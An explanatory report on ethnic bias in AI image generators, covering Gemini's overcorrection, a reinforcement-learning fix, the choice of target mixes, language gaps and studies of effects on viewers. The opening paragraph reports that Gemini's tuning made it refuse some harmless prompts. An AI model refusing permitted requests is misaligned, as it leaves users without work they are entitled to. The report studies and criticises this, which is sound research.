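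The tuning also affected requests that should not have produced a range of people. According to AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, widely shared pictures showed a Black woman as a US founding father, and Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. AP couldn't verify which prompts had produced them. Raghavan said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Google apologized and stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

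An instruction to vary ethnicity should apply only when the request leaves ethnicity open. This is hard to check because a prompt can limit ethnicity without mentioning it. In a prompt for a soldier in the German army of 1943, for example, the date and the army make some depictions inaccurate. A system that looks only for words such as "Black" or "Asian" would vary ethnicity here just as it would for a person walking a dog.

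Google has said little about how it fixed the problem. Michigan Public (2024) quotes a note to staff in which chief executive Sundar Pichai promised updated product guidelines, better launch procedures and more testing. In August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that pictures of people would return with a new model, Imagen 3. It mentioned technical improvements and better evaluation sets but didn't explain what had happened to the diversity tuning. Imagen 3 became available in all languages, but pictures of people returned first in English and only for paying users.

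Google's *Imagen 3* (2024) reports the perceived skin tone of people in images generated from generic prompts. The share in the four darkest of the ten Monk shades rose from 8.9 percent in Imagen 2 to 18.3 percent in Imagen 3, while the share in the three lightest fell from 69.2 to 63.6 percent. Since East Asian and white people can have the same skin tone, these figures don't show whether the Asian share changed.

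No public counts compare the ethnicity of people in Gemini's images before and after its hidden tuning, in English or any other language. The viral pictures included both Black and Asian people, so the tuning apparently increased both groups in at least some scenes, but nobody outside Google can tell how much it changed the images from ordinary requests. A later Google model, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, drew no Asian people for the plain prompts in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, so any correction that remained by January 2026 was not enough for those prompts.

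### Retraining the image model

Developers can also change the model so that varied people appear without extra words in the prompt. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates images, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring images more likely.

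Most such methods score each picture separately. That can't reward variety, because a single portrait can't be both Asian and Black. Onoda and colleagues score sets of pictures instead. Their method, MultiMaxPO, uses five categories: white, Black, Asian (East and Southeast Asian), Indian (South Asian) and Latino. Training on each prompt works as follows:

1. The model draws 16 pictures for a neutral prompt, such as one for the face of a person.
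2. CLIP, here used as a classifier, gives every picture a score between 0 and 1 for each category. The five scores add up to 1.
3. For a set of five pictures, the method takes the best score in each category and adds these maximums together.
4. Each picture gets credit for how much it improves on the best scores of the others, averaged over the possible sets.
5. The training adjusts the model toward pictures with more credit, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

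The score for a set $S$ is

$$G(S) = \sum_{d=1}^{5} \max_{x \in S} r_d(x)$$

where $r_d(x)$ is the score of picture $x$ in category $d$. If the classifier were always certain, five white people would score 1 and one person from each category would score 5. A second white person adds nothing, while the first Black person adds a full point.

With certain labels, the expected score for five independent pictures depends only on the shares $q_d$ of the five categories:

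$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \sum_{d=1}^{5}\left[1-(1-q_d)^5\right]$$

The score is highest, at about 3.4, when every category has a share of 20 percent. At the original shares of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, shown below, it is about 2.6, and raising the Black share by one percentage point would add about 25 times as much as raising the white share by the same amount. Training therefore most strongly favors increasing the shares of the rarest groups.

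Onoda and colleagues trained on 1,080 neutral prompts and tested on 200 occupations that were not in the training set, with 16 images each. The independent classifier FairFace then labelled the faces:

| Perceived ethnicity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White | 56.6% | 27.2% |
| Asian | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| Black | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| Indian | 5.7% | 14.3% |
| Latino | 23.8% | 31.0% |

The method nearly doubled the Asian share and raised the share of non-Asian people of color from 33 to 54 percent. The total variation distance from an equal split fell from 0.40 to 0.18. When the researchers scored each picture separately instead, the white share stayed at 59 percent.

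The increase in Asian faces is more reliable than the increases in Latino and Indian faces. Onoda and colleagues labelled the pictures with three classifiers, and all three agreed on only 14 to 26 percent of the faces that FairFace labelled Indian or Latino. CLIP, which supplied the reward, labelled 212 of 500 real white faces as Latino. The model could therefore get some of its reward for Latino faces by generating people whom many viewers would call white. On the images where all three classifiers agreed, the mix still moved much closer to an equal split, so mislabelled faces don't explain the whole improvement. No human raters have checked the results.

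The pooled shares also look more balanced than the shares within individual occupations. After training, 19 percent of the 16-image batches included all five categories, up from 9 percent before. If every occupation had the pooled shares in the table, about 66 percent of batches would include all five. Some groups must therefore still be concentrated in certain occupations.

After training, automatic scores for visual appeal and for how well the images matched the text stayed the same or rose slightly. Two competing methods that change the generation process without retraining lowered the text-match score by about 30 percent. For 80 prompts about objects, landscapes and other scenes without people, the share of images with a visible person was 2.2 percent before training and 1.6 percent after. One training run took the equivalent of about 20 hours on a single high-end chip, and the finished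 model is no slower to use.

The method also worked on FLUX.1-dev, but less well. The TVD from an equal split fell from 0.49 to 0.34, and the results varied more between training runs. Each training step used an eighth as many images, which may explain part of the difference.

All the prompts were in English, and small changes in wording weakened the correction's effect. On the original test prompts, the researchers' fairness score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.28. When they asked for "a professional headshot", "a portrait" or "a candid photo" of the same workers, it rose by only about 0.11. Translating a prompt into German changes it more than these rewordings do. If the improvement didn't carry over to German, the gap between the languages would grow, because English users would see a more varied mix of people while German users saw the old one.

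Training on German prompts might solve this, but it would be harder to start because MultiMaxPO can only reinforce people the model already draws. Klassert and colleagues found a Black share of 0.5 percent with German prompts in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an earlier version of the retrained model. At that rate, only about 8 percent of 16-picture batches would contain a Black person, so clear examples to reward would be rare.

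Retraining doesn't remove the problem Gemini had, either. Onoda and colleagues acknowledge that an equal split doesn't suit prompts whose context implies a particular group. They tested occupations and scenes without people, so it is unclear whether the retrained model would make German soldiers of 1943 more racially varied.

### Who chooses the mix

Every correction requires a target mix of people, and one can object that choosing it is a political decision that engineers shouldn't make for everyone else. The methods above lend this objection some support. An equal split over five categories sets the white target at 20 percent, which is nearly twice white people's share of the world population but less than a third of their share of US physicians. Adding Middle Eastern people as a sixth category would lower every target to about 17 percent.

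The usual reply is that an uncorrected model also imposes an ethnic mix. A system that draws 96 percent white people for "a person" does this as much as one that aims for 20 percent. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* calls an image model's default "a normative statement" about who counts as a default person. Developers decide which pictures to collect, which filters to apply and which outputs to reward, and these decisions produce the default even if nobody intended a particular ethnic share.

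This reply is partly convincing, because no setting of the model is neutral. But it doesn't show that an equal split is the right target, or that a provider may impose one without telling users. It also doesn't excuse pictures that contradict the request, such as Gemini's images of the founding fathers, which people can agree were wrong even if they disagree about the best mix of people in images of accountants.

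*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a method that starts from a declared target distribution, generates prompts for each subgroup in those proportions, and then checks whether the images match the target. Outsiders can then dispute the target and see whether the system met it. However, the check measures skin tone, so a provider that declared a target for Asian people would still need to count faces separately.

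## What the gaps mean for users in different places

A German speaker who asks for images of an accountant may get a higher share of white people than an English speaker does. A Chinese speaker may still get mostly white faces, and a Hindi speaker may get people who look Indian, many of them in saris. Whether any of these results is a fault depends on who the system should show when the user doesn't specify, and people disagree about that.

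The differences are large enough to matter in ordinary work. At the shares Klassert and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 12 staff portraits for a company brochure would include about four people of color with English prompts and most likely none with German ones.

### Matching the user's country

One rule is to show people who look like those living where the user lives. Someone in Seoul who asks for a picture of a nurse probably wants someone Koreans would accept as a nurse in a local hospital. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar suggestion from workshops on cultural representation, that a system could find out where the user is and choose the picture accordingly. Adobe describes a version of this for Firefly.

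The prompt language is a poor guide to where the user is. People speak French in Lyon, Dakar and Montreal. A system that treated French as a sign of France would show mostly white people to users in Senegal, and one that averaged over all French speakers would show a mix that matches none of the three cities. Relying on the user's location can also fail, for example when someone in Berlin designs a poster for readers in Nairobi.

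Country matching also does little for people who belong to a minority. For *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan interviewed 14 Stable Diffusion users from 12 countries. Each looked at 50 pictures for each of two English prompts that named their nationality, gender or both. A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he identified with in either set. "Canada is no longer a country of tall white guys with beards," he said. A woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh saw nobody from her community among 50 pictures of Bangladeshi women.

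If a group has a share $p$ of the pictures, a user from that group sees nobody like themselves in $n$ independent pictures with probability $(1-p)^n$:

| Group's share | Nobody in 4 pictures | Nobody in 50 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 61% |
| 5% | 81% | 8% |
| 10% | 66% | 0.5% |
| One sixth | 48% | 0.01% |

The Canadian's experience is therefore strong evidence that the model didn't draw Canadians in proportion to the population. If a tenth of Canadians looked like him, a proportional system would leave such people out of 50 pictures about once in 200 tries. The Bangladeshi woman's experience is weaker evidence of a mismatch, because if her community makes up 1 percent of the population, a proportional system would leave it out of 50 pictures more often than not.

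An Indian man from a city accepted that most pictures would show rural people, because most Indians live in the countryside, but he expected one or two of the 50 to show a life like his. Guaranteeing each group a minimum number of pictures would help small groups, but it would overrepresent some of them relative to their share of the population.

The Canadian's prompts already named Canada, but the model still drew a narrow stereotype of Canadians. An Argentinian man likewise found that the images left out his country's Black and brown people. So a provider can't make images match Canada's population by adding "in Canada" to the prompt. It would have to set each group's share directly.

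### Matching the world, or giving every group an equal share

A user who writes only "a person" has excluded nobody, so one could argue that everyone alive should have the same chance of appearing in the image. This would at least keep the countries with the most photographs online from determining who appears.

The world's racial mix is a reasonable default for "a human being" but a poor one for requests that imply a local setting, such as a school, because few schools have that mix. According to population figures compiled by Wei and colleagues, about 17 percent of the world's people are Black and 11 percent are white. If images followed that mix, a user in Lagos who asked for a teacher would get a Black teacher about one time in six, and a user in Warsaw would get a white teacher about one time in nine.

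Giving each racial group an equal share of the images makes small groups as visible as large ones. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) call equal shares perhaps the most intuitive target, though they also want users to be able to choose another. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL into 12 versions, one for each combination of six races and two genders, and had the system pick a version at random for each picture. Changing the odds of picking each version changes the mix of races and genders in the images.

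When the system picked every version equally often, the white share of accountants fell from 80.5 to 17.4 percent, and the Asian share rose from 0.01 to 15.2 percent. The shares were still uneven, with the classifier labelling 27.9 percent of the accountants Middle Eastern and only 5.8 percent Latino. Either some versions produced images of the wrong group, or the classifier confused these two groups, which it often does.

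In the same study, the original model drew 91.7 percent of its sushi chefs as Asian. An equal split over six groups would make five sixths of the chefs non-Asian, which might suit a restaurant in Chicago but would surprise a user in Osaka.

AlDahoul and colleagues tried a second method, in which GPT-4 checks whether the prompt mentions a country, nationality or ethnicity and adds a random race if it mentions none. This avoids overriding what the user specified. But a Japanese-language prompt for a sushi chef names no country, so a user in Osaka could still get a chef of a random race.

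### Letting the meaning of the prompt decide

Another view is that the language of the prompt should make no difference. Holtermann and colleagues start from the intuition that prompts with the same meaning should produce similar pictures. This would treat speakers of all languages alike, so coworkers who write in different languages would get comparable results. DALL-E 3 comes close to this standard for German and English.

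However, the rule only requires the same mix in every language, without specifying which mix. A provider that ignores the language could give everyone the default that English speakers now get, unless it also chooses a target such as equal shares.

Holtermann and colleagues argue that whether the language of a prompt should affect the image depends on what the prompt asks for. Language may reasonably influence an image of the president's house, but an image of a medieval knight should depend only on the prompt's meaning. They want future systems to adjust to the type of prompt.

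This is more plausible than any single rule, but Holtermann and colleagues' examples are easier than the accountant. Each country has its own president's house, so the user probably has one in mind. The prompt's language helps to identify it but may not be enough, since more than a dozen Spanish-speaking countries have presidents. Accountants work everywhere, and Holtermann and colleagues don't say which treatment a prompt for one should get. Someone would have to sort such prompts, and errors could produce pictures as inappropriate as Gemini's German soldiers.

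A system could also ask for more information when it is uncertain, or show several options, as Kiden and colleagues recommend. In their workshops, a request for a "standard breakfast" almost always produced bacon and eggs. Some participants accepted that an ambiguous request needs a default, but objected to the default always being Western. One wanted a request for a doctor to return images with a range of people and settings, so that users could pick the one that fits.

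When a user is choosing a picture, it seems best for a system that returns four portraits to make them differ on purpose. The user's choice then shows what they had in mind. This doesn't help when software requests a single picture and nobody chooses, so a provider would still need a default for those cases.

### When the right group appears but looks wrong

A system could meet any of these targets and still disappoint the people it depicts. In *Imagining the Far East*, Lan, An and colleagues (2025) asked 36 East Asian users to audit DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3. Twenty were Chinese, nine Korean and seven Japanese, and 25 were women. Each wrote their own English prompts to try to create pictures of an attractive East Asian woman, then reviewed the results in an interview and said whether they saw any bias.

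The participants made 675 images. From their comments, Lan and colleagues identified 18 perceived biases in four groups:

| Pattern | Separate biases | Reports | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westernization | 7 | 144 | Heavy eye makeup, sharp cheekbones, broad smiles |
| Sexualization and feminization | 7 | 64 | Revealing clothes, doll-like skin |
| Overuse or misuse of cultural symbols | 3 | 63 | A mother in a kimono at the park |
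| Racial stereotype | 1 | 13 | Slanted eyes |

Westernization accounts for about half of the reports, and a count of Asian faces would probably miss it. Some participants also objected that a woman looked Thai or generally Southeast Asian. Because most audits count East and Southeast Asian people together, a system could reach the right Asian share for Japan with faces that Japanese users consider foreign.

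Some of the complaints are partly about taste. The participants had an average age of 23, all had a college education, and the task was to draw someone attractive. Their dislike of thick eyebrows, for example, doesn't show that East Asian women don't have them. Participants were satisfied with 43.7 percent of the images, and nobody was satisfied with their first one. But no comparison group asked for attractive women from Europe or the United States, so the study can't show that the systems serve East Asian users worse.

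The comments about eyes show how hard it is to please everyone with one kind of face. Participants listed double eyelids as a sign of Westernization and slanted eyes as a racial stereotype. In the study by Kiden and colleagues, the youngest Korean evaluator found a picture with double eyelids demeaning, while two evaluators aged 57 did not. A varied set of images would include both kinds of eyes, so that neither would seem to be the standard.

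Kiden and colleagues worked with 59 people from 19 countries. Thirty-four took part in workshops, where experts on culture warned against a universal checklist and argued that members of a culture should judge pictures of it. The researchers therefore had small groups from eight countries rate 312 Gemini images, three for each of 13 prompts per country. The prompts covered themes such as birthdays, breakfast and families.

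Evaluators found stereotypes in nearly 75 percent of the images and considered about half of those demeaning. The results varied widely by country. The Ugandan group called 60 percent of its images demeaning, partly because even those of the capital, Kampala, showed poor, rural scenes. The Swiss group found stereotypes in every image but called none demeaning, explaining that the images matched the idealized picture Switzerland promotes of itself.

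These percentages are rough. Each group had about three people, and average agreement within groups, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from −0.06 in the Nigerian group to 0.53 in the Pakistani one. Gemini also returned suspiciously similar pictures when similar prompts were entered within a short time, so the 312 images probably amount to fewer than 312 independent samples. The reasons evaluators gave are more informative than the percentages. In five of the eight groups, for example, people said the clothes came from their culture but were too elaborate for everyday life.

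Most of these prompts named a country or a group, but Ghosh and colleagues also tested one that named neither. They showed 133 crowdworkers 50 pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had made for "a front-facing photo of a person", and asked each worker to choose 20 and rank them by how closely they matched the worker's expectations. On average, each picture was chosen about 53 times. Four of the five pictures most similar to the rest of the set were chosen only 31 to 39 times, and the picture that people most often ranked near the top was 40th of 50 in similarity to the others.

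The model's most typical person therefore didn't match what people expected. But the published results don't give the ethnicity of the person in each picture, so the mismatch could be due to age, gender or picture quality rather than ethnicity.

All three studies used English prompts and recruited English speakers. Holtermann and colleagues say that about 20 percent of the world's population speaks English fluently. The evidence therefore leaves out the users who depend most on prompts in other languages. Kiden and colleagues partly acknowledge this limitation, noting that prompts in other languages might give different results.

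### Whether the pictures change what viewers believe

Millions of people see generated pictures without writing a prompt. To test whether such pictures affect beliefs, AlDahoul and colleagues ran four experiments, with plans registered in advance. The participants were native English speakers living in the United States. Each saw six faces, answered questions about each one, and then estimated a percentage. Some saw a one-sided set and others a varied set. The researchers told some participants that AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had. For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

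| Percentage to estimate | One-sided set | Effect | Varied set | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people among US chefs, dietitians or journalists | Six white people | Not significant | One person from each of six races | Lower |
| Men among US accountants, mathematicians or tailors | Six men | Higher | Three men, three women | Lower |
| Middle Eastern men with beards | Six bearded men | Higher | Varied facial hair | Lower |
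| Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | Six with head covers | Higher | Three with, three without | Lower |

AlDahoul and colleagues measured the effect of each set of pictures against the estimates of people who saw no pictures. They show the sizes of the effects in a chart and give only their direction and significance in the text. Describing the pictures as AI-generated made no significant difference.

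The first row is the most relevant to ethnic shares. Seeing pictures of six white people did not significantly raise participants' estimates of the white share, perhaps because they already expected these jobs to be mostly white. The experiment could still have missed a small effect. If the groups who saw pictures also had about 135 people each, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a Cohen's $d$ of about 0.34, where $d$ is the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

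The lower estimates after the varied set, which AlDahoul and colleagues describe as a reduction in bias, aren't necessarily more accurate. Only one sixth of the people in that set were white, compared with 63 percent of US physicians, a profession with good figures. If the white share of dietitians is similar, the pictures could push estimates below the true share. Participants also had to note each person's race just before giving their estimate, which people scrolling past an advertisement don't do.

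The beard and head-cover experiments followed from a measurement of how similar the faces in each group are. AlDahoul and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL to generate 1,000 pictures per race and compared the faces' embeddings. White faces were the most varied and Middle Eastern faces the least, with an average similarity of 0.61. After they fine-tuned the model on a varied collection of real portraits, that average fell to 0.41. The experiments suggest that this similarity matters, because six similar men were enough to raise the estimated share of Middle Eastern men with beards.

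Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured how people's choices changed after they saw AI-generated images. They showed 100 participants sets of six real portraits, with a man and a woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and Black), and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants then saw Stable Diffusion images of financial managers, 85 percent of them white men, three at a time for 1.5 seconds. A control group saw abstract patterns instead. Everyone then repeated the task.

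After seeing the generated pictures, participants increased their choice of white men from 32.4 to 38.2 percent. In the control group, the figure fell from 28.4 to 27.3 percent. The net effect is about 7 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 to 13 points and a Cohen's $d$ of 0.46. Glickman and Sharot replicated the finding in a slightly different follow-up.

White men were chosen more often, mostly in place of Asian and Black people. The share of choices that went to Asian people fell from 34.9 to 31.7 percent, and the share that went to Black people fell from 17.8 to 15.7 percent. Nearly all of the drop for Asian people was among women. Because most of the generated managers were both white and male, the experiment can't separate the effect of race from that of gender.

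Telling people they are dealing with AI doesn't clearly protect them from its biases. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy and then saw biased answers from an AI. They picked up more of the bias when they knew the answers came from an AI than when they believed a person had given them. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* covers five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults. A summary of the paper reports that less stereotyped AI content led to fewer biased choices of content. Awareness alone did not stop people from choosing stereotypes that seemed harmless.

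### From the prompt language to the viewer

None of these experiments varied the prompt language. There is evidence that German prompts produce image sets with a higher share of white people in several models, and separate evidence that the mix of faces can shift viewers' judgements a few minutes later. The claim that German prompts change what viewers in Germany believe is an inference from these two findings.

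In the first experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues, each set of six people included either no people of color or five. A set of six workers generated by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium would include an average of 1.9 people of color with English prompts and 0.2 with German ones. If estimates shift in proportion to the number of people of color shown, changing the prompt language would shift them by about a third of the difference between the two experimental sets. For DALL-E 3, which produces nearly the same mix in both languages, the shift would be about 4 percent of that difference.

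German prompts give results close to the all-white set. At Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's shares, six workers in a row would all be white 82 percent of the time with German prompts and 10 percent of the time with English ones. All-white sets didn't significantly change estimates in the United States, so the main consequence of German prompts may be that viewers miss the effect of a more varied set. Germans might respond differently, because they may start with different beliefs about who does these jobs.

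Stereotyped dress probably affects local users and distant viewers differently. Someone in Delhi sees how people there dress for work every day, so a few pictures of saris are unlikely to change their beliefs. A viewer in Ohio has less to compare the pictures with, much like the Americans who estimated how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads. The user in Delhi is more likely to be irritated and to have extra work. Participants from minority cultures told Kiden and colleagues that they needed more attempts to get a usable picture. A Rohingya man from Myanmar had tried almost every AI platform without getting a picture that looked right to him.

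Other consequences remain predictions. A Ugandan evaluator worried that pictures of grass-thatched huts would put tourists off, while the Swiss group thought stereotypes of Switzerland might attract them. No one measured the effect on tourism. AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that one-sided pictures could discourage people from entering certain professions, but they base this on earlier research into stereotypes and other media. Their own experiments measured only estimates. Glickman and Sharot say it is unknown how long the change they observed lasts.

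Researchers could test the effect of language directly by showing one group of people in Germany pictures generated from German prompts and another group pictures of the same jobs generated from English prompts. They would ask both groups what share of workers in those jobs are white, right away and again a few weeks later. If the full contrast between an all-white and a varied set has a medium effect ($d$ = 0.5), the language difference in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium would have a $d$ of about 0.17. Detecting that reliably would take roughly 500 people per group.
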